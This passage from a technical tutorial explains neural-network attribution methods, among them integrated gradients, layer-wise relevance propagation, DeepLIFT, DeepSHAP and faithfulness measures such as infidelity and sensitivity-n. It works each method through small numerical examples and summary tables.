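Integrated gradients is complete when computed exactly, so any gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output comes from the approximation. A user can compute this gap with two extra evaluations of the network and add steps if the gap is too large. This check doesn't work for KernelSHAP, which forces its estimates to have the correct sum. Evaluating the gradient at the midpoint of each step also helps. With ten steps, it reduces the absolute gap on N from 0.062 to 0.001.

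Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each step gives the derivatives for all inputs at once. By comparison, a single walk for the Shapley value takes 10,000 evaluations on a 100 by 100 image if each pixel is one input.

A small gap does not guarantee accurate scores, because errors can cancel. For the model a² − b² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the exact scores are 1 and −1. A one-step approximation gives 2 and −2, which correctly sum to zero but are each twice the exact score.

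### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. This seldom affects integrated gradients. The line in the saturating example crosses a kink at its midpoint, but a single point does not change an integral.

Integrated gradients can be undefined when the line from the baseline to the input runs along a kink in the function. For example, max(a, b) has a kink wherever a = b. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), a equals b at every point on the line, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere along it and the integrated gradients are undefined.

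Software still returns scores where the gradient is undefined, because programs commonly set the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0. Suppose a network computes the maximum of a and b as ReLU(a − b) + b. With this convention, a scores 0 and b scores 1 when a = b. If another network computes the maximum as ReLU(b − a) + a, the scores are reversed. The two networks compute the same function, so the software violates implementation invariance as well as symmetry at this input.

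Nearby inputs have well-defined scores, but a small change in the input can change the scores sharply. At (1.01, 1), a is the larger input along the whole line, so it receives 1.01 and b receives 0. At (1, 1.01), the scores are reversed. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that ReLU and max units can make integrated gradients this sensitive, and that smooth models limit the sensitivity. If the partial derivative with respect to input i never exceeds M in absolute value, and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the score of input i changes by at most M + L·r/2 per unit of distance, where r is the width of that input's range.

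Smoothing the network also avoids undefined scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with the softplus function, ln(1 + exp(αz))/α, which approaches the ReLU as α grows. They prove that the integrated gradients of the smoothed network approach those of the original, provided that no segment of the line lies on a kink. For max(a, b) at (1, 1), where the original scores are undefined, the smoothed network gives each input a score of ½ for every α.

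### Logits and probabilities

A classifier offers more than one output to explain. Its last layer produces a number zₖ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret pointed out that g can be any function, so the logit gradients can take almost any form without affecting the classifier's predictions.

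Suppose a classifier with input features a and b has two classes with logits a and 0, so its probabilities depend only on a. Adding 5b to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the derivative of the class 1 logit with respect to b rises from 0 to 5. Integrated gradients is linear, so its scores for that logit change by the scores for 5b. The standard training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it does not determine what function is added to both logits.

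This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two sets of logits are different functions. A user therefore has to decide which function to explain, and papers differ on this. Sarpong and Commey define f as the logit of the chosen class, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues explain the probability in their image experiments.

Explaining the probability removes the effect of g, but a probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so gradient saliency can be close to zero for a confident prediction, as in the saturating example. Explaining the difference between two logits also removes the effect of g, and this difference does not flatten in the same way, but the scores then apply only to the comparison between those two classes.

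## Layer-by-layer rules and the networks for which they are exact

Gradient methods and the Shapley value treat a network as a single function. Layer-by-layer methods instead work backward through the network's computation. They divide the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divide each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on back to the inputs.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

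Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. A neuron's relevance is the share of the output that it receives. Take a network with inputs a = 2 and b = 1 and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b) = 3

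h₂ = ReLU(a − b) = 1

output = 0.5·h₁ + 2·h₂ = 3.5

The neurons h₁ and h₂ contribute 1.5 and 2 to the output, so these are their relevances. Inputs a and b contribute 2 and 1 to h₁, so a receives two thirds of the relevance of h₁ and b receives one third. They contribute 2 and −1 to h₂, which sum to 1, so a receives 2 times the relevance of h₂ and b receives −1 times.

| Neuron | Relevance | Passed to a | Passed to b |
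|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| h₂ | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |

Each neuron passes on exactly the relevance it received, so the relevances in every layer sum to 3.5. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text classifiers, calls this the layer-wise conservation principle. If it holds at every neuron, the input scores sum to the output, which is completeness for a baseline whose output is zero.

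### Where the total leaks

Most networks also have biases, constants that each neuron adds to its weighted inputs. Software adds a small stabilising constant ε as well, because the shares are fractions whose denominator can be close to zero. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) gives the resulting rule, known as ε-LRP. Neuron j passes to neuron i the relevance

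Rᵢ = zᵢ / (Σz + βⱼ ± ε) · Rⱼ,

where zᵢ is the value of neuron i times its weight, βⱼ is the bias, and ε takes the sign of the rest of the denominator.

If h₂ has a bias of −0.5, its value falls to 0.5 and the output falls to 2.5. The relevance of h₂ is now 1, which splits into 4 for a, −2 for b and −1 for the bias. The total relevances of a and b are still 5 and −1.5. Their sum, 3.5, exceeds the output by 1 because the bias, which is not an input, receives −1.

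The stabiliser ε makes every neuron pass on slightly less relevance than it received. With ε = 0.1 in the network without the bias, the denominator for h₁ rises from 3 to 3.1, and h₁ loses 3% of its relevance. For h₂, whose two contributions partly cancel, the denominator rises from 1 to 1.1 and the loss is 9%. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, describes the purpose of ε as absorbing relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory.

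In a ReLU network, ε-LRP with ε = 0 gives the same scores as gradient times input. Here the gradient is 2.5 for a and −1.5 for b, and multiplying by the inputs gives 5 and −1.5 with or without the bias. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) states the equivalence for ε-LRP in general, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) builds on it. Like gradient times input, LRP can therefore give an important input a score of zero when the network is saturated.

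*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) notes that the rule works badly for activation functions whose output is not zero when their input is zero. A sigmoid neuron, for example, outputs 0.5 when its inputs cancel. If two inputs contribute 0.02 and −0.01, the neuron outputs about 0.5025. The rule divides this output in the ratio of 2 to −1, giving the inputs scores of about 1.005 and −0.5025, roughly fifty times their contributions.

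### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which avoids the leak through biases by distributing differences from a baseline. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records how much each neuron's activation changes. A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels.

For a function of one number, such as a ReLU, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses a multiplier:

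m = (change in the neuron's output) / (change in the neuron's total input)

DeepLIFT uses the multiplier in place of a derivative. It multiplies it by the weights and combines the results across layers as backpropagation does, so a single backward pass gives all the scores.

In the network with the bias, take (0, 0) as the baseline. The total input to h₂ rises from −0.5 to 0.5, while its output rises from 0 to 0.5, so its multiplier is 0.5. The multiplier for h₁ is 1. The scores are

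a: 2 · (0.5·1·1 + 2·0.5·1) = 3

b: 1 · (0.5·1·1 − 2·0.5·1) = −0.5

They sum to 2.5, which is the full change in the output. *Robust Explainability* describes the Rescale rule as equivalent to gradient times input, but in this network the two methods give different scores.

The multiplier also removes sudden jumps in the scores. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU with a bias of −10. As x passes 10, its gradient-times-input score jumps from zero to slightly more than 10, although the output has barely risen. DeepLIFT's score for x rises smoothly from zero along with the output.

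Integrated gradients also gives 3 and −0.5 here. Along the straight line from the baseline, the total input to each neuron in the first hidden layer changes at a constant rate, so DeepLIFT's multiplier is exactly the average slope. In deeper layers the rate varies, so DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods converge as the input increments become small.

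The Rescale rule can assign zero attribution to an input that affects the output only in combination with another. For example, a network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the ReLU outputs zero at both points, so its multiplier is zero and x₁ receives the entire output of 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates a neuron's positive and negative contributions and computes the Shapley value of each group. In the example, the positive contribution to the ReLU is 1 and the negative one is −3. The positive contribution raises the ReLU's output by 1 if added first and by 0 if added second, so its score is the average, 0.5. The negative contribution's score is −0.5. After the subtraction, each input receives 0.5, which is its Shapley value.

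One test of the rules used a network that recognises handwritten digits. The test erased up to 20% of each image's pixels, choosing those whose scores most favoured the true digit over a target digit, and measured how far the network's output moved towards the target. RevealCancel did best. Integrated gradients performed about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was rare in this network.

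In another test, on artificial DNA sequences, one task was to detect whether the binding patterns of two proteins were both present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in every layer made the scores noisier. A task that requires both patterns favours a rule that shares credit between joint causes, so the result is little evidence of how the methods compare on other tasks.

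### Two networks that compute the same function

Layer-by-layer rules depend on how a network arranges its calculation, so they can violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two networks:

P(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Q(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function, because the outer ReLU receives the same input in both when x₁ is at least 1, and both output zero when x₁ is below 1. At (3, 1), both output 1. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ at that point, with a baseline of (0, 0) for methods that need one.

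| Method | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, biases left out of the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, biases in the denominator, ε = 0 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

In P, the network subtracts 1 after combining x₁ and x₂, so the rule scales down both scores, whereas in Q it subtracts 1 from x₁ alone, so the rule lowers only the score of x₁.

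Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different scores for the two networks, but this depends on how LRP treats biases. If it leaves them out of the denominator, the scores are complete here but differ between the networks. If it includes them, LRP equals gradient times input and depends only on the function, but the scores sum to 2 while the output is 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues say the violation occurs because the chain rule fails for ratios of finite changes. This failure requires a neuron with several inputs, as in P and Q, where one ratio covers the joint effect of inputs that the network could have combined at different stages. In a chain of functions of one variable, the ratios multiply correctly because the intermediate changes cancel.

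Guided backpropagation, an older method, fails differently because it discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass. In P, the signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is never positive, so x₂ always scores zero. Yet with x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0, so the method violates single-change sensitivity.

### What DeepSHAP approximates

Lundberg and Lee's DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley values of a network's inputs by computing Shapley values for the simple parts of the network and combining them with DeepLIFT's multipliers. Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values with a fixed baseline.

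The size of the error depends on the network. The exact Shapley values for P and Q at (3, 1) are 1.5 and −0.5, so the Rescale rule is exact for P but wrong by 0.5 on each input for Q. RevealCancel gives the exact values for both networks, but it is not exact in general because it treats all positive contributions to a neuron as one group. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (3, 1), it gives 2.25 and 0.75, while the Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5. Both pairs sum to the output of 3, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

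*Explaining a prediction in some nonlinear models* (Izzo, 2019) describes DeepSHAP as using the average input as its baseline. For a nonlinear network, the output at the average input usually differs from the average output. For example, if a is equally likely to be −1 or 1, ReLU(a) is 0 at the average input, but its average is 0.5. Averaging the scores over many baselines instead explains the difference between the network's output and its average output.

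### Affine regions and a limit on one score per input

As long as no ReLU switches between zero and a positive output, the whole network computes an affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The ReLUs therefore divide the input space into regions, each with its own weights w and constant c:

f(x) = w·x + c

The weights are the gradient. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that the constant is the sum of each bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. In the network with the bias, gradient times input gives 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The derivative of the output with respect to the bias of −0.5 is 2, so the bias contributes −1, which brings the total to the exact output of 2.5.

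This decomposition is exact for every ReLU network, but it attributes part of the output to the biases. For the saturating network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it attributes the entire output to the output bias of 1 and none to the input.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that one score per input cannot in general replace the fuller decomposition. They consider two requirements:

- Weak dependence: within a region, the scores depend only on w and c, and not on where in the region the input lies. Gradient saliency satisfies this.
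- Completeness: a fixed rule can recover f(x) from the scores and x. In the version with a baseline, the rule recovers f(x) − f(x′) from the two points and the scores at each.

If completeness meant that the scores themselves sum to the change in output, the conflict would follow directly, because the scores would stay constant across a region while the output changed. Srinivas and Fleuret use a looser definition that allows the rule to multiply the scores by the inputs, for example, so their result covers more methods.

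Their proof compares the number of parameters with the number of scores. With D inputs, the function in a region has D weights and one constant, but there are only D scores, so two different functions must share the same scores. A rule that recovers the output from the input and the scores would have to return the values of both functions throughout the region, which is impossible because they differ. For instance, with one input, 2x + 1 and 2x + 3 both have a gradient of 2, so the gradient and x = 1 do not determine whether the output is 3 or 5. Another kind of score could separate these two functions, but some other pair would then share the same score.

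The argument holds only if the scores vary continuously with the weights and the constant, an assumption left unstated in the published proof. Without continuity, a contrived score could store two numbers in one by alternating their digits.

The version with a baseline has two exceptions. The first is when the input and the baseline lie in the same region, where the constant cancels and the weights times the distances give the exact change. A linear model has only one region, so this always holds for the observation weights of a linear state-space forecast. The second is a ReLU network without biases, in which the constant is zero in every region.

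Integrated gradients is complete, so it cannot have weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ score 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The ranking reverses, although x₁ has three times the effect of x₂ at both points.

Their function is zero everywhere else, so it has jumps that no ReLU network can reproduce, but the same thing happens in the small network with the bias. Integrated gradients gives b a score of −0.5 at (2, 1) and +0.1 at (1.2, 0.6), which is in the same region. At both points, raising b slightly lowers the output by 1.5 times the increase. The scores differ because they also reflect the region that the line from the baseline crosses before reaching each point.

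### Networks without biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, study networks that are non-negatively homogeneous, which means that multiplying every input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number:

f(αx) = α·f(x)

Removing the biases from a ReLU network is enough to achieve this. It also works with leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of each negative value, and with layers that take an average or a maximum.

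In such a network, the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, except at zero itself. The average gradient along the line therefore equals the gradient at the input, so integrated gradients from a baseline of zero equals gradient times input. One backward pass gives exact scores with all six properties. More generally, if f(αx) = αᵏ·f(x), integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by k.

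Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases. The table shows how often the correct label was among the network's top five guesses, and the average relative difference between gradient times input and a numerical estimate of integrated gradients.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
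| AlexNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.4% | 90.3% | 98% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 91.1% | 94% | 0.0% |

The loss of accuracy was small, and the remaining differences come from the numerical estimate. Exact scores that take little computing time are useful when training uses attributions, for instance to discourage a network from relying on certain inputs. In such a task, expected gradients needed about 32 baselines per example to match the bias-free method. Hesse and colleagues found that this would take about 130 times as much computing time on ResNet-50.

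A network without biases must output zero when every input is zero, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem for some data. The method also fixes the baseline at zero, so inputs close to zero tend to receive low scores. If such a network is used for forecasting, doubling every past value must double the forecast. That is reasonable for a series without a natural scale, but not for one that returns to a fixed level, such as an inflation target, unless the data are expressed as deviations from that level.

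Removing the biases also does not remove interactions. The function min(x₁, x₂), for example, is homogeneous, so attribution methods can still disagree about it.

### Neural additive models

A neural additive model avoids interactions altogether. It passes each input through its own small network and adds the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each fᵢ can be as nonlinear as the data require. As in any additive model, the score of input i is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Subtracting the baseline term keeps the score from depending on a constant that training could move from one small network into β without changing any prediction.

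*Neural Additive Models for Nowcasting* (Jo and Kim, 2022) applies this design to time series, with a separate small network for each variable at each past time step. "Nowcasting" here means predicting the next step. In a test on artificial data with five related series and three series of noise, the noise received almost no credit in 1,000 training runs.

They also predicted the next values of seven series of load and oil temperature measurements from electricity transformers. The table shows R², the share of variation that each model explained, for the first of two transformers. Informer uses attention, LSTM is a recurrent network and SCINet uses convolutions.

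| Model | Hourly data | 15-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 0.747 | 0.900 |
| Informer | 0.741 | 0.887 |
| LSTM | 0.701 | 0.879 |
| SCINet | 0.770 | 0.904 |

Additive models gave the best results for the second transformer. The results were close, which suggests that interactions added little to one-step forecasts of these series. An additive model would lose accuracy on data where interactions matter.

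### Gates and attention

Many networks for sequences multiply one computed value by another. A gate, for example, is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of a signal passes through:

output = gate × signal

A gate of 0.5 multiplied by a signal of 4 gives an output of 2. Gradient times input attributes 2 to each factor, for a total of 4, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline attributes 1 to each.

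DeepLIFT's original rules do not cover products, and Shrikumar and colleagues left its use on recurrent networks as an open question. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* finds that DeepLIFT does not produce meaningful results on recurrent networks with multiplicative interactions. Its example is ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂), which outputs 2 at (3, 1). If DeepLIFT replaces only the ReLU derivatives with multipliers, each input scores 2, so the scores add up to 4 instead of 2. Integrated gradients gives 1.33 and 0.67, which add up to the output.

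Two simple rules restore conservation. One treats the gate as a constant weight and passes all the relevance to the signal. The other passes half to each factor, which matches integrated gradients for a product with a baseline of zero. The gate's half must then pass back through the sigmoid that usually computes the gate, and LRP's basic rule can produce very large scores there.

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, updates its memory c with two gates:

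cₜ = forget gate · cₜ₋₁ + input gate · new signal

If we treat the gates as constants, this is a linear recursion. Repeated substitution then gives each past signal a weight equal to its input gate times all later forget gates, much as it gives the observation weights of a Kalman filter.

Attention takes a weighted average of values computed from different parts of a sequence, and the weights also depend on the sequence. Holding the weights constant makes the layer linear in the values, so each part contributes its weight times its value. The weights alone are a poor substitute for attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in an LSTM with attention, a word can also influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state.

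Treating gates as constants gives no credit to an input that acts only through a gate. For example, if the output is a·b, where a is the gate and b = 4, changing a from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 4. Yet a scores 0 and b scores 4, which violates single-change sensitivity. The scores also depend on which factor the designer calls the gate. If b were the gate, a would score 4, although the function is the same.

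### State-space layers inside deep networks

Some recent networks for long sequences contain linear state-space layers. Each of these layers has an exact decomposition if its matrices are fixed, but the network as a whole does not, because of the nonlinear functions between the layers.

A single ReLU after the linear state-space layer can make the whole output come from an interaction between inputs. Let the layer compute m = 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂, and let the network output ReLU(m − 1). If x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, or if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, then m is 1 and the output is 0. If x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, then m is 2 and the output is 1.

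In Mamba, a widely used selective state-space network, even the state-space layers are nonlinear, because their coefficients depend on the current input. *MambaLRP* (2024) traces relevance through the architecture, finds the layers where standard propagation breaks conservation, and replaces the rules in those layers.

A simplified selective layer shows what holding the coefficients constant achieves. Let the state follow

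hₜ = (1 − gₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + gₜ·xₜ, with gₜ = xₜ/10,

for inputs between 0 and 10. Starting from 0, the inputs 2 and 5 have gates of 0.2 and 0.5, and the state moves to 0.4 and then 2.7. With the gates held constant, the first input contributes 0.5 · 0.2 · 2 = 0.2 and the second contributes 0.5 · 5 = 2.5, which sum to 2.7. Gradient times input gives 0.4 and 4.8, which sum to 5.2.

The constant-gate scores are complete, but unlike observation weights in a linear model, they do not give the effect of changing an input. If the second input rises from 5 to 6, its weight of 0.5 implies a state of 3.2. The actual state is 3.76, because the gate also rises, to 0.6.

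## What faithfulness means and how far one score per input can reach it

Completeness tests an attribution against a single change, moving every input at once from its baseline to its actual value. Faithfulness measures also test other changes, such as removing a few inputs, and an attribution can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Measures of faithfulness

Most measures use the drop in output when someone removes a set S of inputs:

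D(S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

Removing an input usually means replacing it with its baseline value. For example, the nonlinear forecaster N = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1·a²·b forecasts 1.9 at the input (2, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). Removing only a lowers the forecast by 1.6, to 0.3. Removing only b lowers it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 1.9.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* introduced a property called sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n inputs to sum to the drop from removing them:

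Σ φᵢ = D(S), for every set S of n inputs, where the sum covers the inputs in S

If n is the total number of inputs, this is completeness. If n is 1, each score must equal the drop from removing that input alone, which is the score the occlusion method assigns.

Faithfulness correlation is a looser version. It draws random sets of inputs of a fixed size and correlates each set's drop in output with the sum of its scores. The correlation is high when the scores rise and fall with the drops, whatever the scale of the scores. On N, for example, scores of 100 and 1 correlate perfectly with the single-input drops of 1.6 and 0.7.

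Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, does penalise errors of scale. It is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual drop:

infidelity = E[(Σ wᵢ·Iᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change to the input, and wᵢ is a score per unit of change, such as a contribution divided by the input's distance from the baseline. The scores that minimize infidelity depend on the choice of I. They are close to the derivatives at the input if the changes are tiny, but if the changes set inputs to their baseline values, they are the scores that best predict the effect of removing inputs.

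*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* illustrates the difference between small and large changes with two investments, whose combined value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar earns more in the second investment because its coefficient is larger. But if an investor puts in x₁ = $1,000 and x₂ = $50, the contributions are $1,050 and $500, so the first investment accounts for more of the total.

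Two measures that Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020 use only the set R of inputs with the highest scores:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the output depended on R, and low sufficiency is good because it means R supports the output without the other inputs.

The two measures can conflict. Consider max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), and let R contain only x₁. Removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, so both measures are 0, which is the best possible value for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness. For min(x₁, x₂), removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both measures are 1, which is the best value for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency.

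Retraining tests change the model as well as the input. Sarpong and Commey describe ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), in which evaluators remove the highest-scoring features from every example and train a new model on the rest. The attribution does well if this model loses more accuracy than one trained after random features are removed. ROAR therefore favours attributions that give high scores to features whose information the other features cannot replace. KAR (Keep And Retrain) keeps only the highest-scoring features.

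### When scores can predict every removal

Scores with sensitivity-n for every n would predict the effect of removing any set of inputs. Such scores exist if and only if the value function is additive, which means that there are fixed numbers c₁, …, cₙ with

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ cᵢ for every set S, where the sum covers the inputs in S.

If v is additive, removing a set of inputs lowers the output by the sum of their cᵢ, so the scores φᵢ = cᵢ predict the effect of every removal.

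For the converse, suppose that some scores φᵢ predict every removal. Removing all the inputs gives

v(all) − v(∅) = sum of all the scores.

Removing only the inputs outside S gives

v(all) − v(S) = sum of the scores outside S.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives v(S) − v(∅) = sum of the scores in S. This holds for every S, so v is additive.

For N, the single removals require scores of 1.6 and 0.7, which sum to 2.3, but removing both inputs lowers the output by only 1.9. The excess of 0.4 is the interaction term, which the sum counts twice because removing either input eliminates it.

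With a fixed baseline, a model has such scores at every input only if it is additive. A non-additive model can still have them at particular inputs. For example, if the interaction term in N were 0.1·a·(a − 2)·b, it would be zero at a = 0 and a = 2. Scores of 1.2 and 0.3 would then predict the effect of every removal at (2, 1), even though the model would not be additive.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* connects sensitivity-n with linear models, for which all the methods it compares agree and satisfy sensitivity-n for every n. Sensitivity-n requires only that the model be additive, but gradient times input can fail to satisfy it even then. For a² + b, gradient times input assigns the first input 2a² instead of a².

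The theorem concerns the value function, so even a linear forecaster can fail if inputs are removed by deleting them. In the Kalman filter with signals of 3 and 0, deleting the first signal lowers the forecast by 1, deleting the second raises it by 0.5, and deleting both lowers it by 1. Scores of 1 and −0.5 would match the single deletions, but they sum to 0.5 rather than the 1 needed to match the joint deletion.

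### Attribution methods as linear fits

When no scores predict every removal, one can still look for the closest fit. For N, the least-squares scores minimise

(φₐ − 1.6)² + (φ_b − 0.7)² + (φₐ + φ_b − 1.9)².

The solution is 1.467 for a and 0.567 for b, and each of the three predictions misses by 0.133. These scores also have the lowest infidelity when the three removals are equally likely. Yeh and colleagues derived the general solution:

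w = E[I·Iᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I·(f(x) − f(x − I))]

This is the formula for a linear regression of the drops on the changes. Sarpong and Commey write that methods with completeness "in expectation" minimise infidelity, but the best scores for N lack this property because they predict an average drop of 1.356 over the three removals, while the actual average is 1.4. The scores also lack ordinary completeness, since they sum to 2.033.

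In 2022, Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju argued that many attribution methods approximate the network with a linear model near the input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood (the set of inputs where they compare the two models) and their loss (the error they minimise). Some losses compare outputs and others compare derivatives. If the loss is the squared error in the derivatives, the best slope for each feature is its average derivative over the neighbourhood. Integrated gradients takes this average along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies it by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values.

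The table applies this view to N and adds the least-squares scores. The errors are the predicted drop minus the actual drop.

| Method | What the linear model fits | Scores for a, b | Error, removing a | Error, removing b | Error, removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times distance | Derivatives at the input | 2.000, 0.700 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives along the line | 1.467, 0.433 | −0.133 | −0.267 | 0 |
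| Occlusion | Outputs after single removals | 1.600, 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Shapley value | Outputs after all removals, with completeness imposed | 1.400, 0.500 | −0.200 | −0.200 | 0 |
| Least squares | Outputs after all removals, weighted equally | 1.467, 0.567 | −0.133 | −0.133 | 0.133 |

In every row, the error for removing both inputs exceeds the sum of the other two errors by 0.4, the size of the interaction. This holds for any pair of scores, so the absolute errors cannot total less than 0.4. Every method in the table except gradient times distance reaches that minimum, and the choice among those methods depends on which removals matter most. For the linear forecaster L, all five methods give scores of 1.2 and 0.3, and every error is zero.

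Han and colleagues proved more generally that no method gives the best approximation in every neighbourhood. They recommend choosing a method whose neighbourhood and loss suit the question, and checking that it recovers a linear model exactly.

### How the error grows with the number of inputs

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies the smallest error that any scores can achieve as the number of inputs, d, grows. The error is the sum of the absolute errors over all 2^d subsets of the inputs. One example is the product x₁·x₂·…·x_d, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0. Removing any input makes the product zero, so for zero error the scores in every non-empty subset would have to sum to 1.

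They calculated a lower bound on the total error for d = 2 to 20 inputs and found that it closely followed the exponential curve −1.030 + exp(−1.171 + 0.665d). They conjectured that the pattern continues for larger d.

For this product, a short argument gives the exact minimum. The inputs are interchangeable and the total error is a convex function of the scores, so no scores do better than the best equal ones. For even d, a score of 2/d for every input is optimal, and the total error is

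C(d, d/2) − 1,

where C(d, d/2) is the number of subsets that contain half of the inputs. With 20 inputs the total is 184,755, within 0.3% of the fitted curve. The formula also confirms the exponential growth.

But the number of subsets grows faster, so the average error per subset eventually falls. It is 0.25 with 10 inputs, 0.18 with 20 and 0.08 with 100. The average is low because most subsets contain about half of the inputs, and the scores predict the effect of removing those subsets well. They predict poorly for small subsets. With 20 inputs, they predict a drop of 0.1 from removing one input, but the actual drop is 1.

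You et al. also measure insertion error, which compares scores with the rise in output when inputs are added to the baseline. For the same product, scoring every input zero gives a total insertion error of only 1, because the output stays at zero until the last input is added. An attribution can therefore have a very low insertion error without crediting any input.

You et al. use the sum of two products that share a third of the inputs to show growth in the insertion error. Even for this function, it is hard to get a lower average error than by giving every input a score of zero. With 18 inputs, zero scores give a total error of 128 over 262,144 subsets.

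You and colleagues attribute these errors to correlated features, but their proofs involve no data distribution. The cause is interaction between inputs.

Scoring groups of inputs removes the error. You et al. prove that if the terms of a polynomial involve m different groups of inputs, then m scores are enough to predict the effect of every insertion and removal. N needs three scores: 1.2 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.4 for the pair. Removing an input also removes every group that contains it, so the scores correctly predict that removing a lowers the output by 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6.

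Their Sum-of-Parts method builds a network around this idea. For each example, it forms up to 20 groups, each with 20% of the features. An existing network makes a separate prediction from each group, and the output is a weighted sum of those predictions. The output divides exactly among the groups, but each group's prediction still comes from an ordinary network.

### When the measures disagree

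Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four inputs for which three measures each rate a different attribution best. The output is 20 with all four inputs present. Removing them one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. In the table, infidelity uses only these single removals, and the other two measures use the two inputs with the highest scores.

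| Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but it has the worst sufficiency because its two highest-scoring inputs produce an output of only 1 on their own.

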